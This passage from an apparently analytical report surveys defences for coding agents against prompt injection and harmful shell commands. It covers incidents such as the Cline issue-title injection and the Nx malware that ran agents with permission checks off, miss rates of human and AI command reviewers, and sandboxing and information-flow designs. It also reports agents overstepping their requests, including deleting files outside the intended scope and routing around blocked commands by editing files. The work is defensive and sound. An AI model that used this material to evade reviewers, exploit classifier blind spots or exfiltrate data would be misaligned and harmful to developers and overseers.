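However, these are averages over all of GitHub, and the attackers concentrated on a few well-known projects. The public repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, received four of the 43 attacks between March 7 and August 19, 2026. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and these attacks ran from number 21,573 to number 28,901. That is about one attack in 1,800 items, roughly 1,800 times the average rate. At that rate, the detector would have raised about 22 false alarms for each attack caught. This slightly overstates the attack rate because the range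 begins and ends with an attack. Counting only the three attacks after the first gives about 30 false alarms for each attack caught.

For the Gemini CLI maintainers, a 1% false alarm rate on 7,300 items means 73 false alarms over more than five months, or about three a week, which a person could check. A detector that is useless for GitHub as a whole can therefore still be reasonable for a project that attackers have singled out. Whether a maintainer should use one depends on how prominent the project is and whether outsiders can reach an agent that holds secrets.

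### Cline: an injection through a visible title

The census counts attempts but doesn't measure how many did damage. The best evidence of damage comes from public accounts of individual incidents, although these cover only attacks that somebody noticed.

Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, began using Anthropic's Claude in December 2025 to sort incoming issues on its GitHub project. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent that read it could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that an attacker could get the agent to run code by putting instructions in an issue's title. The attacker could then tamper with temporary files that the sorting job shared with the job that publishes Cline's releases, and so gain access to the publishing credentials.

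A text screen would have checked the title before the agent read it. Stripping HTML comments would not have helped, because the title is visible. For the same reason, Nakibly and Babo would not have counted this attack.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on January 1, 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on February 9, then removed the sorting agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. But Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry from which developers install software packages. On February 17, someone used the token that was still active to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool.

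That version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on users' machines without their consent. It remained available for about eight hours, until Cline replaced it and revoked the token. The harm was small because the intruder added a harmless program, but someone with the same token could have distributed malware.

Cline would have stopped the attack, whatever the title contained, if it had denied the sorting agent a shell, kept the agent's files separate from the release job's, or revoked the right token. It now says future automation of this kind will be read-only with no shell access, and it no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens.

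Cline does not say that the intruder obtained the token through the sorting agent. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside investigation, concludes that the intruder did, and that the intruder had found Khan's demonstration before Khan published it. It is unknown whether a detector would have flagged the issue title.

### Amazon Q: a prompt inside the product

In a July 2025 attack on Amazon Q, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the malicious prompt was in code added to the assistant's Visual Studio Code extension. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a GitHub token with excessive permissions let an attacker add the code to the extension's public repository, and AWS then shipped it in version 1.84.0. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) reports that the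 code called Amazon Q's command-line tool with a prompt asking it to wipe the user's machine and cloud resources. News reports described the attack as a prompt injection, although the prompt did not arrive in anything the agent read.

Screening tool output would have missed the prompt, because the prompt came from the product itself and replaced the user's request. A token with narrower permissions would have kept the code out of the repository, and a careful review before release might have caught it.

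A syntax error stopped the attack. AWS found that the code had reached users but could not run. The extension had more than 964,000 installations, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), so the error may have prevented extensive damage. Because the code could not run, it is unknown whether the model would have followed the prompt. The attacker's intent is also uncertain. TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* relays a claim that the prompt was meant as a warning about Amazon's security.

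### Nx: malware that used the victims' agents

In August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) reports that they were available for just over five hours. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* traces the break-in to a flaw in the project's GitHub automation, which let the attacker extract an npm publishing token. It was a common kind of flaw, in which a script treats text from a stranger as part of a command. No language model read the text, so screening a model's input would not have caught it.

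Once on the victims' machines, the malware collected passwords and tokens itself and also called any installed command-line AI agent, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, to search for sensitive files. The malicious prompt again took the place of the user's request, so a screen on tool output would not check it. Another article titled *s1ngularity*, on the personal site of kfchou, adds that the malware started the agents with their permission checks switched off. Some agents still refused, but many carried out the search.

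The agents' built-in command review could not stop the malware, because the malware could disable it. Fixing the flawed automation would have prevented the break-in, and removing the packages from npm ended their distribution. Datadog Security Labs reports that the first phase leaked more than 2,000 unique secrets. It is unclear how many of those the AI agents found, and how many the malware would have found without them.

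Attackers still use the older kind of flaw. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises a report by The Register on at least 83 posts to 61 public repositories, most made within 43 minutes on September 1, 2026. The posts hid shell commands in HTML comments, but the commands could run only where a project's automation pasted the text straight into a script. Researchers at Radware, the company where Nakibly and Babo work, found evidence that this happened in two cases. Such attacks don't involve an AI agent, so the census leaves them out, and a project that screened everything its agents read could still be open to them.

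### Binance: an internal AI tool with an unclear role

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 was much larger, but it is weaker evidence about prompt injection. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* Vibe Coding (Landymore, 2026) reports that in June an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets. Landymore blames employees who let AI write their code, but these details suggest a different cause.

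The attackers then tricked a second engineer with a fake job interview and a coding test that contained malware. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on October 20 they used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs Binance's transactions.

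Neither article explains how the attackers used the AI tool or mentions planted text. If the attackers sent it requests through the engineer's own account, a screen for third-party instructions would have had nothing to flag. Tighter limits on what one engineer's computer could reach through the tool might have slowed them down, but that also depends on how the tool worked.

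## Checks on the proposed command by people, rules and models

In several of these incidents, a text screen would have had nothing to flag. A command reviewer can still refuse a harmful command, whatever prompted it. Published miss rates for such reviewers range from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the reviewer's attention, the information it has and how obviously harmful the command is.

### People who approve commands

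Only the user knows exactly what they wanted and which branches, servers and files matter, so they should be the best reviewer. But Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most proposed commands are harmless and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

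To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run in either case.

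The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even fresh testers missed about five out of six, so fatigue explains only part of the problem, and showing people fewer prompts would probably not be enough.

People also added very little to auto mode, blocking only six commands it had allowed. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

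Anthropic sells the product that performed best in this comparison. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or passwords at risk. They probably approved commands more readily than they would at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, and a real attacker's command might look less obviously dangerous. The exact 13.6% figure may not apply to developers on their own machines, but the 75-point gap is too large for the setting alone to explain.

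Many users also choose to skip some or all of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow a whole scripting language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It does not make clear whether those are percentages of all users or only of users with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI likewise found, in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, that a sizable minority of Codex users allowed any command beginning with "python".

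Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

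This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may use different modes for different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm overall.

### Rules that match the command's text

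Rules apply the same check to every command. An allowlist names command patterns that may run without further review, and a denylist names patterns to block. Both check the command's text, but the shell can change that text before running it, for example by filling in variables and expanding wildcards, so the command that runs may differ from the one the filter checked.

A command can also start a program whose instructions are stored elsewhere. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a project's standard clean-and-rebuild command. The clean step deletes only old build files in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another. The command is the same in both projects, and the difference is in a file that it reads.

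The security company Adversa AI surveyed eleven open-source agents and found that attackers could bypass the command filters of ten, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

Denylists can also miss commands because a shell offers many ways to do the same thing. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) examined 1,709 real denylists. In every group of projects it compared, more than 44% of the lists left out commands that could do what the list was meant to prevent. Some of the people who wrote the lists did not know about the less common commands. Others deliberately left out multi-purpose commands because blocking them would interrupt developers' ordinary work. Completing a list would require adding 217 commands on average.

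A more careful rule system analyses the command's structure instead of searching for phrases. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built one that receives a single command and some information about the file system, but neither the user's request nor the conversation. CARE first rewrites the command into a standard form. It then scores the type of action, the files involved, any match with 139 known attack patterns and the command's structure, each from 0 to 1, and combines the scores:

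$$\text{score} = 0.3\,s_{\text{action}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{files}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{pattern}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{structure}}$$

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. If the score is between those thresholds, CARE blocks the command when one of the signals is especially strong, and otherwise sends it to a language model for a verdict. For example, a command that scores 0.6 for its type of action and zero for everything else has a total of 0.18, so it goes to the model.

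The researchers tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands, and removed one part at a time to see how much it contributed:

| Version of CARE | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All rules, no language model | 75.9% | 1.8% |
| Without the type of action | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| Without the files involved | 52.7% | 1.5% |
| Without known attack patterns | 60.9% | 0.3% |
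| Without the command's structure | 73.2% | 1.8% |
| All rules and the language model | 75.9% | 0.9% |

The known patterns, which most resemble an ordinary denylist, contributed less than the type of action or the files involved. A plain list of 22 patterns blocked no harmless commands but caught only 17.3% of the dangerous ones.

The false-positive rate was higher on three further test sets, where full CARE blocked between 8% and 13% of the harmless commands. Part of the increase may be because the researchers deliberately included harmless commands that look dangerous.

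In the test above, the language model reviewed 23 commands, and its only effect was to release three harmless ones. It did much worse on 600 commands that an agent had written in response to requests for attacks. Without a guard, 74.8% of them ran successfully. The rules alone cut that to 37.3%, but adding the language model raised it to 52.5%, because the model approved commands that the rules would have blocked. The same model had written the attack commands, which may be why it approved them. A second reviewer that can overrule the first may therefore make a system less safe.

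### Rules, a judge and human approval together

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, March 2026) combines several of these checks on commands from OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the Cline intruder installed. An allowlist lets known safe commands through. Pattern rules and a semantic judge, which assesses a command's purpose, then assign a risk level. Under the strict setting used in the tests, a person must approve any command rated medium risk or above.

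They ran 47 attack scenarios on six models, with and without the added checks. The counts below follow from their percentages:

| Model | Stopped without the added checks | Stopped only by the added checks | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 | 2 | 13 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 23 | 8 | 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 | 2 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 1 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 1 | 38 |

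Across the six models, 156 attacks got past the agent's own defences. The added checks, which combined an allowlist, rules, a judge and human approval, stopped 18 of them and helped least with the models whose own defences were weakest. This is a poor result, although some of the scenarios are mild and only ask for information about the system.

Only one scenario used planted instructions, which were hidden in a file that the agent had to summarise. Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek carried them out whether or not the added checks were on.

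The study reports only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much the allowlist, rules, judge and approval step each contributed. It also leaves tests with real people to future work. If the study counted every approval request as a block, real users would probably have stopped fewer attacks, judging by Anthropic's testers.

Liu and colleagues rebuilt the same set of checks for shell commands and found that it caught 57.3% of the dangerous commands in their collection, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. That is far better than 18 out of 156 (11.5%), probably in part because their collection includes many obvious attacks, which a model might have refused anyway.

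### How auto mode's classifier decides

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards. A settings file inside a repository can't turn on auto mode or turn off the permission checks, so a stranger can't do either by contributing such a file.

Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent read files, search text and edit files inside the project without the classifier's review, because reading changes nothing and developers can check edits in the project's history. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier unless a user's narrow allow-rule already permits them. Auto mode suspends broad allow-rules, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

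The classifier works in two stages. First, a model instructed to block when in doubt outputs a single token, either "block" or "allow". If the output is "block", the model processes the same material again, this time reasoning before it gives a decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. They don't receive tool outputs, so planted text can't mislead the classifier directly. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations, in case a hijacked or overeager agent argues that a harmful command is safe.

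Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the outputs and explanations made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. It missed the fewest of these actions when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier's instructions include more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as sending internal data outside or disabling logging. They also tell it to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. For instance, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. By default, it trusts only the repository the user is working in. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge the script's contents. Commands that depend on a file the agent did not write are harder to judge, because the file's contents would appear only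 in a tool output.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended session, it stops because nobody is there to ask.

### Very different miss rates for the same product

Anthropic and outside researchers have tested the classifier on very different material. In April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* introduced AmPermBench, a set of deliberately ambiguous requests. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to test three products in November. The tests cover different versions of auto mode:

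| What auto mode had to judge | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| 24 out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' retest | 54% |
| AmPermBench, actions that reached the classifier | 70.3% |
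| AmPermBench, all state-changing actions | 81.0% |

The classifier's 0.4% false-positive rate comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. The second stage removes most of those mistakes but also lets more dangerous actions through, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real actions and from 1.8% to 5.7% on the synthetic data theft.

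The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which the agent had tried too hard to help, so they don't show how the classifier handles planted instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the PR" does not authorise it to overwrite the history of a shared branch.

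Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more context, including whether a repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks shows that Anthropic did more than fix the examples Apollo had shared. But Apollo did not report revising its attacks against the improved classifier, so the 7% applies only to attacks prepared in advance.

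### Requests that leave the limits unstated

AmPermBench consists of 128 requests for operations work, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up old files or branches. The user's aim is clear, but the request leaves out something important, such as exactly which files to delete. Each task has a reference answer that lists the permitted targets. The researchers checked each of the agent's 253 actions that changed something against the answer for that task.

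Of those actions, 36.8% were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviewed. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing a file directly. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

The retest helps to explain these rates. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code agent missed 28 of 35. In 132 of these 143 actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the checker about that limit.

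When the researchers added the missing limits to the requests and submitted the same actions again, the results improved sharply:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The starting rates differ from the first run because the checkers don't always give the same answer. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The stated limits also helped the agents. When they repeated all 128 tasks with the limits included, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

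Stronger models did not help Codex or Qwen Code. When Claude Code's checker was switched to Claude Opus 5.5, the new model refused all 197 second-stage requests. Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block, so misses fell from 10 to 1, but false blocks on a separate group of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

The retest also shows a drawback of withholding tool outputs from checkers. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier output. When the researchers used a common checking procedure with several models, checkers without the tool outputs missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, even when the request stated the limits. With the outputs added, they missed 4%. Anthropic accepts this drawback to protect against planted text.

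These high miss rates don't mean that auto mode would approve most commands planted by an attacker. A checker needs no extra rule to block the upload in the invented case. The miss rates are more relevant to an attacker whose command resembles the assigned work, such as deleting one more branch during a cleanup. The retest included 732 runs with planted instructions, but these measured only false blocks, because every out-of-scope action in the study came from an ordinary request.

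### Codex Auto-review

By default, OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit the project and run local commands, but has no network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate Codex agent, the reviewer, decides only on actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as a network connection or an edit outside the permitted folders. In the invented case, uploading the configuration file would go to the reviewer because it needs the network, but deleting the project's own source files would not, because the sandbox already allows edits to the project.

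Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies seven. After four of the denials, the agent finds a safer route. After the other three, it stops and asks the user, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

Unlike auto mode's classifier, the reviewer receives relevant tool outputs along with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the proposed action. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. This information helps it work out who owns a job or what a file contains, but also exposes it to the planted text that misled the agent. Neither company has published a test that attacks the same reviewer with and without tool outputs, so it is unclear which design is safer against prompt injection.

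OpenAI tested the reviewer on synthetic cases in April 2026. It denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's request, and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection when the attack tried to run code remotely, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI also counted injections that tried to delete or alter data, the second rate fell to 90.2%. OpenAI says most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block.

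Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a later version. Even with the limits stated, the reviewer approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and medium risk, though it blocked all 46 that it had rated as poorly authorised and high risk. In 15 of the 16 approvals, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible or small. A reviewer that weighs harm in this way may do well against password theft but still let an agent delete a colleague's files.

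Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 70% in the Trajectory Labs test, which is more independent evidence of its value against planted text. OpenAI does not present Auto-review as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated attackers at OpenAI misled the reviewer into approving commands. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, which limits how often a hijacked agent can try again.

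### Judging what a command does

A reviewer that reads only the command and the conversation can't judge a script it has never seen. Wu, Chen and colleagues therefore built Caper, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and records which files it changes, which credentials it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model then compares that record with the user's request. If the model approves the command, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

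The researchers compared Caper with other reviewers on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 development tasks with a hidden danger, including 275 with instructions planted in files or tool outputs. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly destroys a file. Each of these tasks has a harmless version with the same request and command.

| Reviewer | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
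|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model. Anthropic's own classifier might have done better than the result in the auto mode row. But a stricter reviewer would not solve the problem by itself. When Caper's reviewer had the full conversation but no record of the command's effects, it had no way to tell the harmful tasks from their harmless twins. It blocked 61.8% of the twins, and 17.6% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks still ended in harm.

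The extra work is modest, with a median approval time of 3.2 seconds. The larger weakness is that Caper observes only one run, so an attacker's program might run harmlessly during the trial and do its damage later. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to the defence. The trial run is safe only because the copy has no network connection. With one, a command could send a password off the machine, and Caper can't reverse that the way it can restore a deleted file.

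## Isolation and limits on what a command can reach

Limits like those on Caper's trial runs can also apply to the real run. The operating system starts the command with restricted rights and blocks anything beyond them, so nobody has to judge beforehand whether the command is harmful. The limits also apply to every program the command starts, including programs that a check of the command's text alone would miss.

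### Files, addresses and credentials

Claude Code and Codex build their sandboxes with existing operating-system tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. On Linux, a sandboxed Claude Code command has no network connection of its own. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each requested site against a list of permitted ones.

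The defaults below come from Anthropic's sandbox documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and apply to agents on a developer's own machine.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | Project folder, a temporary folder, folders the user adds | Project folder and temporary folders |
| Read-only inside the project | Git hooks and settings, shell startup files, editor settings, Claude Code's own settings | All of Git's data, Codex's own settings |
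| Network | No sites permitted at first; new ones need approval | Off; commands that need it require approval |

The read-only files matter because other programs run them later. A Git hook, for example, is a script that Git runs when the developer saves a commit. If a sandboxed command could change one, the altered script would run outside the sandbox with the developer's full rights. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits, because without network limits a hijacked agent could send out the developer's keys, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

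The surest way to protect a credential is to keep it out of the sandbox. Codex's cloud version provides secrets while a setup script installs the project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code's cloud version keeps the user's GitHub token in a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent gets a limited credential, and the proxy attaches the real token only after checking, for example, that the agent is pushing to the right branch.

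Local sessions have weaker protection. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys. It has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so the user has to name each file.

### The upload in the invented case

Suppose the model obeys the comment under issue 12 and proposes uploading the configuration file. The file is in the project folder, where commands can read it under either product's defaults, so only the network limit can stop the upload.

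In Codex, the command can't connect unless the user or Auto-review approves. In Claude Code with the sandbox on, the user decides whether to allow the unfamiliar site, or the classifier decides in auto mode. In both tools, if the reviewer approves, the file leaves the machine. Default isolation therefore still depends on command review, but the reviewer has far fewer requests to consider, and each one names the outside address. Claude Code also has a strict setting that refuses unlisted sites without asking.

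The strict setting matters most to people who turn on the sandbox so they can skip all permission prompts. In Claude Code's mode for skipping prompts, the sandbox permits connections to unlisted sites unless the strict setting or an administrator's equivalent is on, so the upload would succeed without one of them.

The developer can also block access to the file itself. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows a Codex profile that lets commands edit a project but denies access to every file ending in ".env", a common name for such configuration files. Claude Code has a similar setting, but it covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file reader runs outside the sandbox and follows separate permission rules, so the developer has to block its access to the file too.

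Hiding the file may stop the agent from testing the export button, which probably needs the database. Claude Code can instead give commands a placeholder and have the proxy insert the real credential in requests to approved sites. That works for web services, but most database drivers don't use the proxy and can't connect from inside the sandbox. The developer would do better to keep the real password out of the project and give the agent a test database.

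### Sandboxes under attack

In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) measured how well sandboxes contain an agent that an attacker already controls. They wrote 17 office and software tasks, such as sorting GitHub issues, and 19 attacks that plant text in the material the agent reads. Once the planted text reached the model, they let the attacker dictate the model's output, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists injected instructions.

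They compared three sandboxes. The lax one allowed everything. The standard one, modelled on Claude Code's local and cloud settings, limited writing to the project and temporary folders and network access to common development sites. The strict one allowed no writing and let shell commands contact only package registries. The researchers also ran 89 tasks without attacks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. These are the results with nobody available to approve exceptions:

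| Sandbox | Attacks that succeeded | Office and software tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |

The strict sandbox was useless for shell work. The standard sandbox stopped 36 of 39 attacks by an attacker with complete control of the model, which no text screen could do. It also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed by 13 to 18 percentage points, mainly because it blocked sites the agent needed.

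All three successes came from the same attack, which changed a file of commands for the developer's code editor to run. The sandbox's rules listed a file with the same name in the project folder as protected, so even a short list of protected files can miss something it is meant to cover.

The attacks were also fairly easy for a sandbox to stop. Eleven were attempts to change a file that runs code later, and eight were attempts to send private data to the attacker's server, which would not be on a list of common development sites. None involved sending data through a permitted site such as GitHub, so 3 in 39 probably understates the risk from an attacker who knows what the sandbox allows.

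Isolation may also explain part of the drop in successful attacks that Trajectory Labs found with Codex's Auto-review on. OpenAI's *Sandbox* defines full access as no sandbox and no approval prompts, whereas Auto-review normally works with the sandbox on. If Trajectory Labs used those settings, the two runs differed in sandboxing as well as review.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

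A sandbox applies the same limits whatever the agent has read. Other designs track where information came from and restrict what it can influence. The two best known are CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., March 2025) and FIDES (Costa et al., May 2025).

CaMeL uses two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the first receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The second reads untrusted text and extracts specific information from it, but has no tools. An ordinary program then carries out the plan. Planted text can change a value in the plan, such as an address, but it can't add a step. To limit the harm from such changes, CaMeL tags each value with its origin and checks the tags against a policy before every tool call.

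*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formally models a CaMeL-style agent and proves a noninterference theorem. Noninterference means that changing a protected input can't change certain outputs. In the paper's example, an injected email can't alter the subject or body of the message the agent sends.

The guarantee holds only if the policies are right and the planning model never reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows how the second condition can fail when one agent passes planted text to another, whose planner treats it as a trusted request.

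This design suits coding poorly. A plan written in advance can work for "send last month's sales total to the accountant", but an agent fixing issue 12 has to read the issue and several error messages before it can plan its steps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the design will cause fewer tasks to fail as models get better at planning and writing code.

FIDES labels information with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines information, the result takes the stricter labels, so it is untrusted if any source is. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one file and Bo, Cy and Di another, only Bo and Cy may read text based on both. Under two basic policies, an important action may depend only on trusted information, and data may go only to people allowed to read it.

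Early systems of this kind controlled tools with predictable effects, such as one that sends email, but the effects of a shell command are much harder to predict. Kim and colleagues tested a simple version that treated all shell output as untrusted and private and required approval for every command. With nobody to approve commands, it completed 21.3% of Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 77.9% in the lax sandbox.

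Their own system, Flowsh, observes the command while it runs. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records which files the command opens, and a proxy records which sites it contacts. Flowsh then combines the labels:

$$\text{command's label} = \text{agent's label} \sqcup \text{labels of files opened} \sqcup \text{labels of sites contacted}$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ means taking the stricter label. Kim and colleagues tested a policy that let a command send data if everything that had influenced the command was trusted, or if the recipient was allowed to read the data.

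For issue 12, the agent is labelled untrusted as soon as it reads the stranger's comment. The upload command then opens the configuration file, which only the developer may read. The command is now both untrusted and private, so the proxy blocks the upload before any data leaves. Flowsh does not need to detect the attack, because it labels all text from strangers as untrusted.

Flowsh holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes, so it can undo them. It applies the changes if the policy allows all of them. If the policy blocks any, the user has to accept or reject all the changes together. Labels stay with the files, so untrusted text remains untrusted in a new session.

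Without an approver, Flowsh stopped all 40 attacks and completed 61.8% of Terminal-Bench tasks, nearly as many as the standard sandbox. With an ideal approver who always answered correctly, it completed 67.8% of the tasks and asked for approval 0.4 times per completed task. The simple version completed the same share but asked for approval 9.4 times per completed task.

Terminal-Bench is an easy case for Flowsh, however, because the researchers labelled its files trusted and public. On the office and software tasks, Flowsh without an approver completed all 24 runs that did not combine untrusted text with private data, but only 6 of the 27 that did. An agent that reads issues filed by strangers while working on a company's private code combines both kinds. With the ideal approver, Flowsh completed 21 of the 27, but Kim and colleagues have not tested whether real people would make better decisions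 with the information Flowsh gives them.

Flowsh also slows work down. A shell call took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the lax sandbox, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer. When a command ends, Flowsh stops every program that command started. This caused 21 Terminal-Bench runs to fail because they needed a server or similar program to keep running.

### What isolation leaves open

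An agent needs permission to change the project, so a sandbox can't stop it from deleting or damaging the project's files. Codex makes Git's data read-only, which protects committed history but not uncommitted work. Claude Code protects only Git's hooks and settings. Frequent snapshots would help in both cases. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes DeltaBox, a system that saves or restores a snapshot in a few milliseconds by storing only what changed.

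Data can still leave through permitted sites. Anthropic warns of this risk with broad sites such as GitHub, which many projects need but where anyone can have an account. By default, Anthropic's proxy checks only the site's name, not the encrypted contents. Limiting an agent to reading web pages doesn't prevent leaks either, because a request for a page can carry data in its address. Kim and colleagues cite OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki.

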